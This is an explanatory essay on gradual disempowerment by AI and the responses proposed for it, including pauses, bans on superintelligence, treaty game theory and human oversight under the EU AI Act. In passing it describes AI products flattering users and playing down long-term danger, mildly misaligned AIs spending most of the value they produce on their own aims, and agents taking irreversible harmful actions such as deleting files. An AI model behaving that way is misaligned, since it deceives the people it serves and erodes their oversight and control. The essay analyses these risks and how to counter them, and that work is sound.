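# Responses to gradual disempowerment by AI: slowing development, human oversight and the alternatives

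## What is gradual disempowerment, and what would a response have to do?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without AI seizing power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if AI systems do broadly what their developers want. They released the argument in January 2025 and later presented it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

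Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence in which nobody takes control. Firms, governments and media companies adopt AI because it does a job better or more cheaply than a person, and people lose the influence that came with doing the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss to be irreversible, so they call the outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what it could have become. Most earlier accounts of catastrophe from AI describe a sudden takeover by a system that becomes far more capable than its makers expected and deceives them.

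Some people want to slow AI development, and others want to strengthen human oversight of AI. Other proposals would spread ownership of AI, give everyone an AI that acts for them, or reform the institutions that AI might weaken. Which of these could work depends on how disempowerment would happen, and on whether the argument for expecting it is right.

### How people lose influence

The argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures have, on the whole, served people fairly well. These are societal systems, large arrangements that people influence and that shape their lives. *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours' career guide to the problem, concedes that they also produce wars and pollution. But the world's population has grown, and people live longer and own more than they did, which would be odd if these systems didn't tend to serve people's interests.

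Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of influence. People exert explicit influence on purpose, for example when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They have implicit influence, whether or not they intend it, because a system cannot run without their labour, thought or consent. A government needs earners to tax and officials to collect the money, and it can only carry out policies that enough officials are willing to implement. In practice the two kinds mix. A strike is deliberate, but it works only if the employer cannot do without the strikers.

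Suppose an insurance company employs two thousand people to settle claims. Its managers would like to pay out less, but they are limited partly because customers can leave and partly because claims handlers who had to reject valid claims all day would complain, resign or talk to a journalist. The handlers also spend their wages in shops that have to please them, and pay taxes to a government that needs the money. In these ways they influence the economy without intending to.

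*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants and how this can weaken their judgement, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. So at first, a handler with an AI assistant settles as many claims as three handlers without one, and the company hires fewer handlers. Later, a rival lets AI settle claims with nobody checking, saves the wages and cuts its premiums. Customers move to the rival, and investors follow. The first company's directors may dislike this, and they may care about their staff. But if they keep the handlers, the company shrinks until it closes or the rival buys it, and the handlers lose their jobs anyway. So the directors automate too, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone.

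The pressure then reaches the directors themselves. 80,000 Hours describes a board that tries to change course against its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. It also describes government officials who no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Leaders who adopt AI early do better than before, so they don't feel they are losing anything, and their competitors copy them.

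Job losses alone would not make this an existential risk. What the company does would also have to change. Its AI works to improve a measure of success, such as the cost of settling a claim, and does so more relentlessly than two thousand people who had scruples and needed rest. Such measures never exactly match what is good for people. When people did the work, their judgement closed some of the gap, and without them it can widen even if every instruction stays the same.

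The losses also spread from one system to the next. As wages disappear, the state comes to depend on taxing AI profits. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to care what they want, and writers on the subject often compare such governments to those of oil states. Automated companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion in favour of more automation. AI-made entertainment and news change what people want, and therefore what they buy and how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these distortions may reinforce one another, which makes the process hard to resist from within any one system. For example, citizens who try to use the state to protect their place in the economy will find that companies have already influenced it.

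People routinely hand decisions to doctors, pilots and pension managers without losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation, treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and, for good, every realistic means of getting it back. By that definition, the insurer's directors are not permanently disempowered just because they have automated. They would be if nobody remembered how to settle a claim, they could not understand the AI's methods, and any attempt to change course would bankrupt the company, even though they would still have the formal right to decide.

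### Losing a share and losing everything

The claims handlers' losses could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off. A former handler might live more comfortably than before, on dividends or state payments, and still have almost no effect on what the economy produces or what the government does. Absolute disempowerment means losing the means to meet basic needs, which could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy and nobody with power had a reason to step in. People who are well off but have no influence have little protection against this, because they can't stop others from cutting their income.

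The obvious remedy for the handlers is money. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects economic power to gather in far fewer hands, but doubts that humans as a whole would lose it to AI. Even if wages vanish, he argues, a small fraction of people will still own capital that AI can invest for them, and governments can tax what AIs earn and give the money to people. Kulveit replied that both solutions rely more on the state, which has to enforce property rights and to collect and distribute the tax. Protecting people in one societal system by relying more on another is called burden shifting, and it makes the second system the weak point. The automation that replaced the handlers also removes much of the government's need for citizens' taxes, so the state may become less dependable for citizens just as they start to rely on it more.

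Davidson answered that wages already depend on the state, and asked why a switch to income from capital would make the state any more important. That is partly right, since nobody keeps a wage for long without courts and police. But workers whom the state treats badly can stop working, which reduces the government's revenue. People who live on state payments have little leverage beyond their votes, if those still count. Shareholders are somewhere in between. So burden shifting seems a real problem for any response that replaces wages with transfers, though it does not mean that transfers must fail.

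### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The most common doubt about the thesis is whether all of humanity would lose power. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that these dynamics would disempower all humans or kill people in huge numbers, but finds it quite plausible that power would concentrate in a smaller group. (The "intelligence curse" is the related idea that powerful actors stop serving people whose labour they do not need.) Davidson reaches much the same view. The people who run the leading states and AI companies number in the dozens, want to keep their power, and could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose it, so they seem unlikely to compete so hard that they all lose. Provided that AI systems do what people intend, Davidson guesses that every human losing power is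 about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems with bad aims of their own.

In reply to Davidson, Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people would be in control. Kulveit argues that a president or chief executive often serves the institution more than they control it, and that developers will build an institution's AI to serve the institution. If a government's AI systems work for the state, the officials at the top end up rubber-stamping what the systems produce. If the systems work for the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Kulveit uses the British monarchy to illustrate the difference between formal and real power. The government does many things in the king's name, including collecting customs, but the king has very little say in how it does them.

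Another reader of Davidson's post made the good objection that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up powers with those cases in mind. This looks more like the traditional story of a takeover than gradual disempowerment. The objection weakens the analogy as evidence that rulers let power slip away without noticing, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that a ruler can keep a title after losing the control that once came with it.

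Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the opposing case, and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario there are around twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, so hundreds of senior people would have to coordinate. AI products flatter their users and play down the long-term danger, because customers prefer that. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing, including the belief that AIs deserve to inherit the future. Nobody expects to die, so even selfish people have no strong motive to stop. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that spend over 99 per cent of the value they produce on their own aims and return only the remainder. Davidson still thinks changes this large are unlikely, and the scenario requires AI systems that are at least mildly misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other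 than what people intend.

Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "aligned". In the same exchange with Davidson, Kulveit uses it to mean roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without gross mistakes. Kulveit concedes that an AI aligned in a much stronger sense, which worked out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection and did it, would remove the problem. Davidson thinks alignment in the weaker sense is enough to make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power. So they also disagree about how much the weaker sense would help, and no evidence yet settles that.

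The claims handlers lose their influence whichever side of this argument is right, but the choice of response depends on which one is. If power ends up with a few people, a response has to spread it or restrain them, and treaties among the powerful would do nothing for everyone else. If the powerful lose it too, they have a selfish reason to cooperate once they realize this. In the discussion under Greenblatt's post, Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* with Luke Drago, added that the interests of the powerful and those of ordinary people have been remarkably closely aligned for about two hundred years. He suggested that it may be worth keeping them aligned even without a precise story of how their separation ends in disaster.

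### Would people resist?

If the process is slow, people should have time to react. Davidson gives this as a reason to leave most of the work until later, when the problem will be easier to understand and better AI can help solve it. An AI takeover or a coup would leave no second chance. But 80,000 Hours warns that once people start to lose power, they may become less and less able to influence what happens next. Waiting makes sense when a harm is visible early and leaves its victims able to respond. Gradual disempowerment may be hard to see early on, because an insurer's first years with AI, for example, could look like a success on every chart its directors see.

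Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to the thesis on different grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), arguing that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, companies automate, which weakens citizens, which lets companies automate more, and society keeps declining with hardly any opposition. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people at the extreme end of the process to "cattle in an industrial farm" and expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers with threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than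 weavers did.

The process would also run at different speeds in different places. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger labour protections, to absorb the shock differently from the United States, and China's ruling party to keep tighter control over deployment than either. Diverging paths, some of them including violent conflict, are therefore more likely than a single, worldwide and permanent loss of influence. One possible break is what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", the point at which people expecting an AI breakthrough react strongly enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before the breakthrough happens.

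This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios are built, and it weakens any claim that the outcome is inevitable, but it offers limited reassurance. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed their scripts. Workers who are no longer needed can still protest, but their success would depend mostly on voters and public sympathy. Differences between countries could help or hinder resistance. A country that protects its workers may stay an exception that others can copy, or it may face rivals that grow faster because they did not protect theirs. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that suppressing the unrest could entrench whoever was in charge. Resistance may therefore be the best hope people have,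 but they will need to have some leverage left when they resist.

### Would handing control to AI be so bad?

Some critics accept that people may give up control but deny that this must be a disaster. Davidson points out that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that an AI that shared their aims could govern better than they do. Refusing to hand over decisions to such a system might be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours allows that a society managed by benevolent AI could look like a utopia, or that humanity might one day decide to leave the future to AIs it regards as worthy descendants. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, likewise leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable, as a dictator's loss of power could be.

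A bolder form of this view compares humans to European aristocrats, who lost their dominance as industry grew. Many of them stayed rich, and nearly everyone else gained. If AIs turn out to have interests that deserve respect, humans could lose relative power just as peacefully while both sides gain from trade. The comparison is weakest on what humans would have to trade. Aristocrats had land, and they lived under laws that other people of similar abilities had reasons to uphold. Humans with no useful labour would depend on property rights that only AIs could enforce. If AIs also earned better returns on their own capital, the human share of wealth would shrink even if those rights were upheld.

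Choosing to hand control to AI is very different from drifting into it. The insurer's directors drifted, trying each quarter to avoid bankruptcy without ever deciding that AI ought to run insurance. 80,000 Hours worries about a future that few people would endorse, in which systems without conscious experience replace humanity or digital agents compete endlessly for resources. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that a succession by AI need not mean doom, but considers a good one very hard to achieve and the chances especially poor if people lose control unintentionally.

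So the objection changes what a good response looks like, but it does not remove the problem. People would need to keep the ability to choose which decisions to delegate to AI, and to take them back. Keeping humans involved in every decision is the wrong goal if AI makes some decisions better.

### What a response has to do

Kulveit and colleagues suggest four categories of intervention. In the summary by 80,000 Hours they are:

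- measuring and monitoring, which means tracking how much influence humans and AIs have in economic, cultural and political systems, and agreeing on warning signs
- preventing excessive AI influence, through rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and cultural norms that support human agency
- strengthening human control, through sturdier democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent people and can hold their own against other AIs
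- system-wide alignment, which means research into keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AIs serving human interests, as opposed to making one AI serve one user.

These are directions more than plans, and Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Some of the directions also shift burdens in the way described above. For example, a tax on AI revenue protects people's incomes through the state. The 80,000 Hours list omits slowing AI development, which is probably the best-known response.

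The argument and the doubts about it do give a way to compare the proposals. Four questions apply to each of them.

1. Which channel of influence does it protect? A response may protect explicit influence, such as the vote, or implicit influence, such as an employer's need for staff, and it may do so in the economy, the state or culture. A new right to vote on how companies use AI would do little for people whose opinions come from those companies' products. If a response works by leaning on another system, it matters what holds that system up.

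2. Who must cooperate? The directors of one insurer can act alone, but they cannot stop their rivals. A national law binds all the insurers in a country and leaves out foreign ones. Some responses need a handful of governments to agree, while others need millions of people to change what they buy. A response also has to reckon with whoever profits from its failure, which at the start includes most of the firms that are ahead.

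3. Does it survive competition? Here a good deal depends on whether keeping people in charge costs something once or costs something every year. Imagine two insurers of equal size, of which one keeps people in charge. If this costs it a tenth of its value once, and both then grow at the same rate, its share of their combined value falls from 50 per cent to about 47 and stays there. If it grows by 10 per cent a year while the rival grows by 20, its share is down to about 15 per cent after twenty years and 3 per cent after forty. Optimists about gradual disempowerment tend to have the one-off cost in mind and pessimists the yearly one. A response can also change the sums, for instance by making every competitor bear the same cost.

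4. Does it still work once human labour has little value? Suppose the claims handlers strike today for a rule that a person must approve every rejected claim. They may well win, because the company needs them. In twenty years it may not need them, and then something other than the threat of a strike has to keep the rule in force, such as a court that the company cannot ignore or customers who still have money and refuse to buy from an insurer without human staff.

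## Would slowing AI development prevent disempowerment?

The most direct response to gradual disempowerment is to prevent or delay the development of AI capable enough to replace people. This approach, called capability restraint, includes slowing, pausing, capping or banning the development of more capable AI. Most of its supporters fear AI that escapes control and kills people, and they designed their proposals for that danger. The same proposals may not suit a slow loss of human influence in which every AI follows instructions.

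### Three forms of restraint

A general pause temporarily stops work on all AI above some level. In 2023 more than a thousand researchers and industry figures called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Their letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes in a draft bill, asked for a pause that covered every key developer and that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. In March 2026 Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed a cruder measure, a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Such a rule would be easy to check because inspectors can see building sites from the air, but existing data centres would keep running and other countries could keep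 building.

Other proposals would ban only particular kinds of AI. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, revised in 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) wants to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and superintelligence, which would far outdo them. On the essay's website, Aguirre says nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until someone can guarantee that they are secure. Companies could still develop what Aguirre calls "Tool AI". The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for it.

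The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, as the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place.

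A single company or country can also hold back alone, for example by spending its lead over its rivals on extra safety work.

| Form of restraint | Who has to agree | What someone has to verify | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pause | All leading developers, or the governments over them | Large training runs and data centres | An amount of computing power, or "more powerful than" a named model |
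| Ban on some kinds of system | Every country able to build them | What a system can do, as well as how much computing it took | A definition of the forbidden abilities |
| One company or country alone | Nobody else | Nothing | Wherever that company or country chooses |

### The case for slowing down

If people slow AI development and the danger turns out not to be real, they lose some years of benefits but can speed up again. They may not be able to regain their influence once they have lost it to AI. This is a reason to slow down for as long as nobody has a concrete plan for preventing that loss, even before knowing how to use the extra time.

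Another good argument for slowing AI development is that it would give workers more time to use their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. As long as that holds, workers can bargain for lasting protections, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board, that they might later lack the leverage to demand.

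A pause would prolong this bargaining power, though perhaps not all of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies and workers stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over a task. An insurer that plans to automate in five years has little reason to train new claims handlers, whether or not the law requires it to wait. A ban with no end date would discourage this investment less than a temporary pause, because employers would have to plan on needing people.

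### Why would anyone agree?

Kulveit sees incentives as the main problem for bans and pauses. Hard power can enforce an agreement, but the parties first need a reason to make one. A simple game shows why that is difficult. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI companies or let them race. The numbers are invented and show each outcome's value to Country A, then to Country B.

| | Country B restrains | Country B races |
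|---|---|---|
| **Country A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Country A races** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by holding back. B is in the same position, so they face a collective action problem in which both race and get 4 each, although both would have preferred the 6 they would each get if both held back.

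Early in 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, each said they would support slowing down if others did too. Sanders's office quoted them in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such statements are welcome but are weak evidence that a deal would hold. The leaders of either country in the table could sincerely say the same, because each country gets 6 if both slow down and only 4 if neither does, yet they would still gain by cheating once the other side had stopped.

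Penalties can make restraint the better reply to a rival that holds back. Suppose a treaty's inspectors have an even chance of catching a country that races while the other holds back, and the punishment, perhaps trade sanctions, lowers the cheat's payoff by 8. The average penalty is then 4, so racing alone is worth 4 instead of 8, which is less than keeping the treaty is worth. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. With these numbers, a country should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to comply.

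Fast verification makes that easier. If the honest country can detect cheating early and restart its own programme, being cheated might leave it with 3 instead of 1. It then only needs to believe that its rival has a better than one-in-three chance of complying.

Nuclear inspectors could check compliance with physical measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say that no comparable method can reveal what harm an AI system will do. They think biological weapons are a closer parallel, because private companies do much of the research and most of it also has peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention still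 has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. The political climate for arms control is also discouraging, since New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

Computing power is easier to measure than abilities, which favours thresholds on computing power over bans that depend on judging what a system can do. Fujimoto and Benz propose using computing power as a basis for checking military AI. Aguirre, who also wants governments to track computing power, writes on the Keep the Future Human site that limits would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think".

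Opponents of restraint often point to China. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* objects to a moratorium on the ground that China is not slowing down. This is a serious objection to one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a verified treaty, because in the table any country that expects its rival to race will race too, even if it would willingly sign a treaty.

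The payoffs also depend on who is deciding. If leaders believed that an AI race would eventually make them lose their own power, winning it might be worth 5 to them instead of 8, and they would keep to a deal even without a penalty for breaking it. If they expected to be among the few who end up owning everything, winning might be worth far more than 8 to them and nothing to most of their citizens. So agreement is easier if gradual disempowerment threatens everyone than if it only concentrates power. Kulveit guesses that the best way out involves AI helping people to coordinate.

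### What a delay buys

Suppose that AI begins displacing workers this year and takes over most work within eight years, while courts, tax systems and political parties need fifteen years to adapt to a world in which few people earn wages. People would then go seven years without economic leverage or anything to replace it. If a five-year pause started immediately and reformers kept working through it, AI would take over most work in year 13, the institutions would be ready in year 15, and the gap would shrink to two years. If nobody started adapting until displacement was felt, the pause would delay both dates by five years, to years 13 and 20, and the gap would still be seven years.

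Real cases would probably fall in between, and displacement might continue during a pause, because a rule against developing new systems would still let insurers keep installing existing ones. The effect of a pause depends on how much faster adaptation runs than displacement while it lasts. If both run at half speed for the five years, the gap stays at seven years. If displacement stops and adaptation runs at half speed, the gap shrinks to four and a half years.

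If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, companies may also advance rapidly once it ends. In the example, if displacement then took five years instead of eight, even the diligent reformers would face a five-year gap instead of a two-year one.

A pause is therefore hard to time. People adapt more readily to something they can see, which favours waiting until displacement is visible, and pausing too early may make them less willing to accept another pause when they need it. But they have the most bargaining power before displacement has gone far. The best time is probably some time after the first large job losses and well before most people have lost that power, and it would be easy to miss.

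### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds an argument on this. Assume that the average person has 40 years left to live. Assume also that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching beats never launching, in expected years of life, whenever

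(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

Waiting can also make AI safer, so Bostrom calculates how long to wait. In his simplest model, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and a little over nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. In a more detailed model, the best approach is to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, because researchers learn most when they can test the real system.

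These results apply poorly to gradual disempowerment. Bostrom treats the danger as a single event on launch day, so a person who lives for 1,400 years without influencing anything counts as a success. On this reasoning, even if that life were only half as good as life now, launching would still be the better choice at any risk below about 94 per cent. A better objection is that most people would not get the extra years if those who controlled AI had no reason to give them the medicine. A pause just before full deployment would give engineers time to test the system, but by then earlier systems might already have taken much of people's work.

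Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive now, and the preface to the online version stresses that other important factors affect the best timing. The argument still angered some readers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI an "abhorrent" position in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning gives older people more reason than younger ones to want superintelligence soon, but Häggström, who is 58, worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65.

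Any case for slowing AI should account for the deaths that faster progress might have prevented. At the current rate, about 310 million people would die during a five-year pause, though nobody knows how many of them would have been saved. A ban that exempts medical AI would give up fewer cures than a pause on all AI above a computing threshold. Bostrom accepts that waiting as long as 50 years for AGI might make sense if death rates looked set to fall steeply without it, which supports the case for narrow bans.

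### Who enforces it?

A ban that works gives a lot of power to whoever enforces it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would need the new department's permission to develop advanced AI and its approval to release a model. The department could also order a dangerous system taken offline, changed or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). Companies that broke the law could forfeit their assets, and some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

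Bostrom warns that an apparatus like this could push the world toward totalitarianism, especially if it had to operate everywhere. Exempting national security would create a different danger, since AI work might move into the military, where the public can see less of it. Here again, burden shifting could make the state the weak point, because a state that kept advanced AI for itself while denying it to everyone else would have the kind of power that makes citizens dispensable.

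Restraint has one advantage over responses that replace wages with payments. While it works, the state still needs its citizens' labour and taxes, so they keep some leverage over the state that enforces it. How intrusive enforcement has to be also changes over time. As long as training an advanced system takes a huge data centre, regulators can watch a small number of companies and leave everyone else alone. If ordinary computers could one day run such systems, which Bostrom mentions as an extreme possibility, enforcing a ban could mean monitoring everyone. A long ban is therefore harder to reconcile with a free society than a short one, unless it also limits progress in chips and algorithms.

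### Displacement below the threshold

An AI that replaces insurance claims handlers only needs to be able to settle claims. Thousands of systems like it could together disempower people even if none of them could overthrow a government, and a ban on superintelligence would leave them all legal.

A lower threshold can ban AI that already exists. The Sanders and Casar bill would also prohibit any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence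 Act*, went further and defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across "a broad range" of tasks, which a good general-purpose assistant might already do.

A threshold in computing operations is clearer, but the amount of computing used to build a system is only a rough guide to whose job the system can do. As algorithms improve, companies can build more capable systems below the same threshold. The bill tries to deal with this by having the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year.

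A bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 comes closer to addressing the problem. It was drafted by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence partly by a capability to "displace" or "render ineffective" the human authorities responsible for a function. That sounds a lot like what happens to officials in gradual disempowerment. But the definition also requires that the system could seriously damage national security, so it probably wouldn't cover AI that officials gladly adopt to process benefit claims.

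Aguirre's line works better than one based on intelligence alone, because AI without much autonomy needs somebody to run it. If the line held, it would protect some of the jobs that full automation would end, but not all of them, since one handler with a good AI assistant can still do the work of three. At the insurer, it would slow the job losses and might stop them before the last handlers left, leaving those handlers some bargaining power.

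### Restraint in 2026

Individual companies' promises to pause did not last well. Sanders's office recalled in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta and OpenAI had both said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could not keep a system safe, and that Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision. Amodei's remark about slowing down if other countries did so also dates from February 2026. It is compatible with Anthropic's decision, since a company that doubts its rivals will stop does best to keep going and ask for a treaty. Even a company that kept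 its promise would probably not delay development for long. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, and the pause would end when a rival caught up.

American policy leaned towards voluntary measures. In June President Trump signed an order creating a process for companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders announced the proposed ban on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its latest model, Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and both versions are still in committee.

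Its prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, though Trump could still veto it. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a law could slow the arrival of more capable systems, but employers could still replace people with the systems they already have.

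The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, committed its signatories to little. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, so the call did not change the choice facing the two countries whose agreement a pause would need most.

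## Would stronger human oversight of AI prevent disempowerment?

Human oversight means that people watch, approve, correct or stop what AI systems do. It applies directly to the systems that employers already have, which slowing AI development does little about.

Oversight can take several forms. A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a handler at the insurance company reads the AI's proposed settlement and signs it. A supervisor can let the AI act alone, watch the results and shut it down if something looks wrong. People outside the company, such as auditors or a government regulator, can check how the system works and punish the company if it breaks the rules. Approving every decision gives the closest control but takes the most labour. Monitoring needs far fewer people, but a mistake may already have hurt someone by the time the supervisor notices it. Auditors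 and regulators see less of the daily work, but they don't depend on the AI's owner for their jobs.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight. Its central rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that build AI the Act classes as high-risk to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and ignore, override or reverse that output. The system also needs a stop button or similar control that halts it safely. Designers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests.

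The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

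None of this applies yet. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to a delay. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of AI rules.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find several gaps in the EU AI Act, especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The Act's high-risk list covers uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and the courts. It includes some kinds of insurance risk assessment, but probably not AI that only settles claims. Companies usually decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk and whether it complies, and outside checks are rare. The risk category is often hard to judge. In one study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not clearly classify nearly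 40 per cent. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that companies building AI must specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige the companies using it to carry them out. An employer could buy a system with excellent review tools but assign only one qualified person to use them.

### Why keep a person in charge?

One reason for human oversight is that somebody should answer for what AI does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Netherlands used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag welfare applicants as high-risk, which contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Since voters cannot punish an algorithm, their ability to hold someone accountable depends on the law making clear who is responsible for it.

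Oversight can also catch errors that testing would miss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on automation, notes that agents can take irreversible harmful actions, such as deleting files or making private data public. Developers build agents to handle situations that nobody planned for, so they cannot test every possible sequence of actions before release, and someone has to judge at least some of those actions as they happen.

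Legally required oversight may help most against gradual disempowerment because it can preserve human roles that employers would otherwise abolish. If a person must approve each decision to reject an insurance claim, the insurer has to keep employees who can refuse, and they would have some of the implicit influence that claims handlers once had. A legal requirement also makes competitors bear the same cost. The AI Act covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU, so they cannot undercut European rivals there by skipping the review. It does not protect European companies from such undercutting when they sell elsewhere.

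Human oversight depends on overseers having the time to review a decision, the skill and information to recognise a bad one, the authority to change it, and a reason to object.

### Is there time to look?

Suppose the insurer's AI settles 10,000 claims a day, as many as 2,000 handlers used to settle at five each. Checking each settlement for three minutes would take 500 hours a day, or about 62 people working eight hours without breaks. The table compares this with other kinds of review, assuming that ten of the day's settlements contain a serious mistake.

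| Kind of review | Hours a day | Full-time reviewers | Serious mistakes that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim, 3 minutes each | 500 | About 62 | 10 a day |
| Every claim, 20 seconds each | 56 | 7 | 10 a day, with little chance of noticing them |
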